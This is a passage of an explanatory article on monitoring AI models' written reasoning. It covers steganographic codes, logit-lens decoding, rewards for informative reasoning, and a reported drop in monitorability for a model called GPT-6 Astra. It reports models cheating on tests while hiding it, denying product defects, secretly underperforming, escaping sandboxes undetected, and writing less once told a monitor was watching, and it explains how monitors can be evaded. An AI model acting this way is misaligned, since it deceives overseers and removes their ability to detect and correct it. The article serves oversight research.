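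Paraphrase is also limited in principle, because a change that preserves a text's meaning preserves everything a later stage can infer from that meaning. A writer who explains an idea with one of eight equally good examples can convey 3 bits through that choice, and a faithful paraphrase will keep the example. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the content of reasoning survives ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by its wording, but that a paraphraser told what to remove can close much of the channel.

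A stricter paraphraser could replace every example with a standard one. But the more content it is allowed to change, the more likely it is to remove something the answer needs, which would make a drop in accuracy harder to interpret.

### Reading the activations instead

Another approach looks for the text's meaning inside the model, without changing the text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and then answer in plain English. They tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher.

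Their main tool was the *logit lens*. A language model's last step turns the activation from its final layer into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to the activation from an earlier layer, which roughly indicates the words represented there. In the later middle layers, the most likely token was often the English word that the model was spelling in cipher. This worked best around layer 58 of 80.

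Fang and Marks tested the method on 50 questions, such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model answered 72 per cent correctly. For each question, they collected the most likely English word at every token, dropped repeats and had a small language model turn the remaining words into a paragraph. A larger model then compared the paragraph with the true reasoning. Keeping only high-confidence words from the logit lens made the reconstructions considerably better. One such transcript includes "need find out where Roosevelt was born", which is close to what the model had written in cipher.

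ROT-13 is an easy case because each encoded word stands for one English word. The researchers also point out that they trained the model on translations of ordinary reasoning and adjusted it only lightly, which may have left English in its middle layers. A code that developed through rewards might not correspond to English as closely. They also did not test ordinary-looking text that carries a hidden meaning. If "large" stood for "heads", for example, the logit lens might just return "large".

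### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning more informative. The method that Bakker and Anwar describe rewards reasoning $Z$ for its mutual information with the output $O$, given the prompt $X$. The model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt, and pair $i$ receives the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right],$$

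where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning texts.

Suppose there are four pairs, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the expression in brackets is $\ln(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the reasoning is so vague that the output is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero. Within each group, the researchers cap rewards at the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the less informative texts.

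The reward uses neither a monitor nor labels for bad behaviour, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor. But the reward could encourage a private code, because it uses the model's own probabilities to measure how informative a text is. If the model learned that "large" meant heads, writing "large" before "heads" would earn a high reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their earlier work and found anecdotal signs of it.

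The newer method therefore limits how far the model can change its outputs *after a given reasoning text*, compared with the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta R_{\text{MI}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(O\mid X,Z)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

$R_{\text{MI}}$ summarises the rewards of the less informative texts, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over the starting model's outputs. The informativeness reward trains only the reasoning tokens, and the penalty for exceeding the limit trains only the output tokens. Giving "large" a new meaning would change the output that follows it and use up some of the allowance $\epsilon$, but a code that the starting model could already read would use none of it.

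The researchers tested the method on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, including GPT-OSS-120B after a length penalty. On a set of difficult science questions, a judge model's combined score for the completeness and readability of that model's reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

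The second was a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem and to keep this out of its reasoning. The third was a customer-support model that denied product defects. It had learned to conceal its reasoning from documents about monitoring, without any reward for doing so. In both cases, a separate model tried to detect the behaviour from the reasoning:

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
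|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated or denied a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these cases detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected cases, as a share of all | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row is the rate of bad behaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed. For the support model, every rate except the share detected is for conversations about products that had a defect.

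Most of the improvement in coding came from the model cheating less, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. The researchers swapped reasoning texts between the original and retrained models and found that the retrained model mainly wrote different reasoning, which the original model would also have turned into correct code. A model can earn the reward either by admitting that it cheats or by changing its behaviour to match its reasoning, so the reward doesn't specifically favour honesty.

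Without the limit on output changes, the coding model cheated in only 10.7 per cent of cases, but just 20.7 per cent of its programs were correct. The remaining two thirds or so failed even the visible tests. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of the programs that didn't cheat, compared with 3.9 per cent with the limit. The support model, on the other hand, stopped denying defects altogether without the limit.

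The method also helped with a model whose reasoning had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe responses from partial reasoning rose from 60.5 to 70.2 per cent. But the method sometimes made reasoning much longer. On a set of ethical questions, another model wrote about twice as many sentences as before.

These results are better evidence about omitted reasoning than about private codes, because the degraded models had mostly left information out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest guarding against codes more directly by calculating the reward from an outside model's probabilities. Reasoning would then earn a reward only if it let a model that had not learned the code predict the output.

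## What this means for monitoring AI systems' written reasoning

Reading a language model's reasoning is a good way to monitor it only if the model uses that text to do the task. On a hard enough task it has to, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before writing something down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, builds on this fact, describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety, and urges developers to study how to preserve it.

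### Why hard tasks make a model write

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results only from lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones, so information inside the network only moves up the stack. With $L$ layers, a calculation can have at most about $L$ steps that each depend on the one before, however long the text is. Information gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. If the model writes $m$ tokens before its answer, the limit rises to about $(m+1)L$ steps.

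A model with 100 layers must write at least nine tokens to complete a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps. It will usually need many more, because each token, chosen from 100,000 possibilities, carries less than 17 bits.

The joint paper applies this to severe risks. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, would probably take a lot of planning, and a model has to work through a long plan in its written reasoning.

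That doesn't guarantee that a reader will recognise the plan. The text could be in code, or it could be readable without revealing the plan. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz imagines a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to record train times, as long as they don't write down what the journeys are for.

### Tests and proxies

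AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI researchers proposed three kinds of test for it in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did:

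| Test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
| Process | Set a problem that only a few methods can solve | Which method the model used |
| Outcome property | Set a task where they can check for a property such as cheating | Whether the output has that property |

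The score, g-mean², is in its basic form the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* covers 13 such evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with a filter for intervention cases that are mostly noise.

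These tests measure how a model behaves in situations that researchers set up. Two proxies measure what it could do if it had a reason to hide something. One is how much it can do without writing out its reasoning, usually given as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The other is *controllability*, the share of cases in which the model follows an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words.

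In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuringly low controllability scores for 13 models, between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one small model's score more than tenfold. A month later, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that fine-tuning on some instructions raised controllability on others by an average of 5.9 points, so the low scores might not last.

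### The drop in late 2026

They didn't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without writing, mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
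| Secret underperformance detected from reasoning (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

For the last row, OpenAI told both models to deliberately give wrong answers to some questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. The monitor had access only to their reasoning.

AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a broader set of tasks, estimates that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

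AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned in May that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention. On 2 December, the institute published its measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, where Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

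凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, says that Astra, without writing any working, solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

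In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused in 64 per cent of episodes. The 45 per cent excludes those refusals, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

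A study that OpenAI published on 10 November looks at the causes. It links ability without writing to some changes in architecture and to lower *perplexity* in the base model, meaning the model before it learns to follow instructions or reason at length. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity have less need for written reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The link makes sense because predicting a text well sometimes means working out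 in a single pass what its author worked out in several steps. If the link holds, ordinary progress will keep making reasoning text less necessary, even if no developer is careless.

The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which seems to contradict the March result for a small model. The two results may differ because of what the training rewarded. Mathematics problems don't require a model to control its style, but much of a commercial model's training rewards it for following instructions in its output, and this could carry over to its reasoning. No experiment has tested this explanation.

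### Omitted reasoning and hidden reasoning

Astra's monitorability fell mostly because it wrote less reasoning. Its reasoning was often shorter than Sol's, and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, the difference in monitorability largely disappeared in three test environments, including one where models could cheat on impossible coding tasks.

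It remained in two others. In one set of health questions, for example, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of the intervention. Longer reasoning doesn't fix a mismatched explanation like this.

OpenAI also tested directly for hidden reasoning. Each model had to do a software task while secretly solving a mathematics problem and hiding the answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that Astra normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning in hidden form.

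This is good evidence that Astra can't improvise a code when told to, but it has two limits. As Mowshowitz points out, the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics. Also, a code that developed during training might work only on the tasks that produced it. A better test for such a code would be to paraphrase Astra's ordinary reasoning and then measure Astra's accuracy.

However, paraphrasing a model's written reasoning can't reveal what the model left out. In one controllability test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so the answer evidently didn't come from its written reasoning.

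Astra also sometimes writes less reasoning when that reasoning could expose what it is doing. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected every successful attack until Astra received a message saying that such a monitor was watching. After the message, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to evade the monitor, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still detected every successful attack.

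### Vectors that nobody was meant to read

Some architectures let a model do more before it has to write. With *recurrent depth*, a network runs the same group of layers several times for each token. In the design of Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the state starts as random noise $s_0$, and a block of layers $R$ updates it $r$ times:

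$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,r,$$

where $e$ represents the text so far. The final layers use $s_r$ to predict the next token. More rounds give the model more computation without any more text.

This resembles a rollout of a learned dynamics model, but only the last state contributes to the loss. Backpropagation trains the earlier states only to be useful to later ones, and no local loss ties them to a meaning. Like a transformer's other hidden states, they have no ordinary meaning, so no part of them is readable.

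Such a state can also hold far more information than a word. A vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) presents this capacity as an advantage, because it may allow more complex reasoning than tokens do.

The argument from necessary writing still holds for models with recurrent depth as long as the number of rounds is small. The state resets at each token, so running 32 layers twice allows a chain of 64 steps, the same as an ordinary 64-layer network. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, argues that the two networks should be about equally hard to monitor. The larger risk, it argues, is that a developer could increase the number of rounds later with little or no extra training.

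A network that passes an unreadable state from each token to the next would be a much bigger change. With 100 layers, such a network could take a million steps in sequence over 10,000 tokens, and none of those steps would have to appear in the text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many dependent steps a system can take between points where people can read its state. The measure clearly separates such a network from today's models, and even from much larger versions of them.

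### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information cited an anonymous source in reporting that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics thought that no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because others would follow.

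Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, added that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It may reduce the need for written reasoning, but so does making a model larger.

Pachocki's figure is good evidence against the claim that Astra does most of its reasoning out of sight. It is much weaker evidence on whether Astra is harder to monitor, and OpenAI's own system card confirmed two days later that it is. Depth limits the number of dependent steps but not how much a model achieves in each. AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon without writing was more than eight times Sol's.

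OpenAI's later publications don't establish how much recurrence contributed. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or rewards on the reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with communication and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki doesn't list architecture, but OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without writing. Mowshowitz thinks the drop is too far outside the earlier trend for greater capability to be the only cause.

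The cleanest test would be to train two models to the same perplexity, one with recurrence and one without, and compare their time horizons. Only a developer with OpenAI's resources could do this at Astra's scale.

### What developers should do

OpenAI's long-standing rule is not to base rewards on the reasoning text. Pachocki explains that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. If training rewards only results, the model has no direct incentive to conceal anything in its reasoning, but penalties on the output can still affect the reasoning, and graders have sometimes seen it by accident. The rule also can't make a model write down what it no longer needs to, so Astra's reasoning could have become shorter even if OpenAI had followed the rule perfectly. The rule is still worth keeping because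 breaking it can do real damage, as Google's small training run showed.

Another position is to accept some loss of monitorability in exchange for a better model. OpenAI released Astra partly because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions in its tests. The company says it won't accept losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Mowshowitz notes that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning, which weakens this defence. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) reject the trade on grounds of accountability, arguing that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

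How much developers would give up by refusing the trade depends on what causes the loss. If recurrence causes it, they can drop that one technique and lose some efficiency. If lower perplexity causes it, they would have to stop improving their base models, which is close to stopping AI progress altogether. The November study suggests that lower perplexity causes at least part of the loss. Developers could partly avoid the problem by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this becomes less attractive as the extra computation adds up.

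Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning, as Bakker and Anwar propose. In Google DeepMind's framework, a reward for being informative needn't conflict with the reward for the output, though it seems to break the rule against rewarding reasoning text. The method suits Astra's main problem, omission. Asking for openness doesn't seem to be enough, since Astra's monitorability fell when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable but didn't rise when told to be more so.

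Even so, this kind of training changes what a model tends to write without making the writing necessary for its reasoning. If Astra can do 30 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing it down, a habit of writing it down will last only until something favors leaving it out. This approach is therefore more reliable against careless omission than against deliberate concealment.

The remaining option is to rely more on actions and activations. Monitoring actions works well when the harm requires a visible act. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing, although AISI's sandbox results show that a monitor of actions alone can miss a great deal. Monitoring actions works badly for deliberate underperformance, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught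 almost none of the multiple-choice questions that Astra and Sol had answered wrongly on purpose, even though it also had access to the reasoning.

Activation monitors don't depend on the model writing anything, so they could in principle cover what shorter reasoning leaves out. Pachocki wants to combine them with monitors of the reasoning, and natural language autoencoders are one early attempt to make activations readable. But the mechanism behind CycleGAN's maps applies to activation monitors too. If developers train a model to pass a monitor, backpropagation can adjust each number the monitor reads. Such monitors are safest if developers never use their outputs in training. They are also at an early stage, and according to The Stack, Korbak wrote in September that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".
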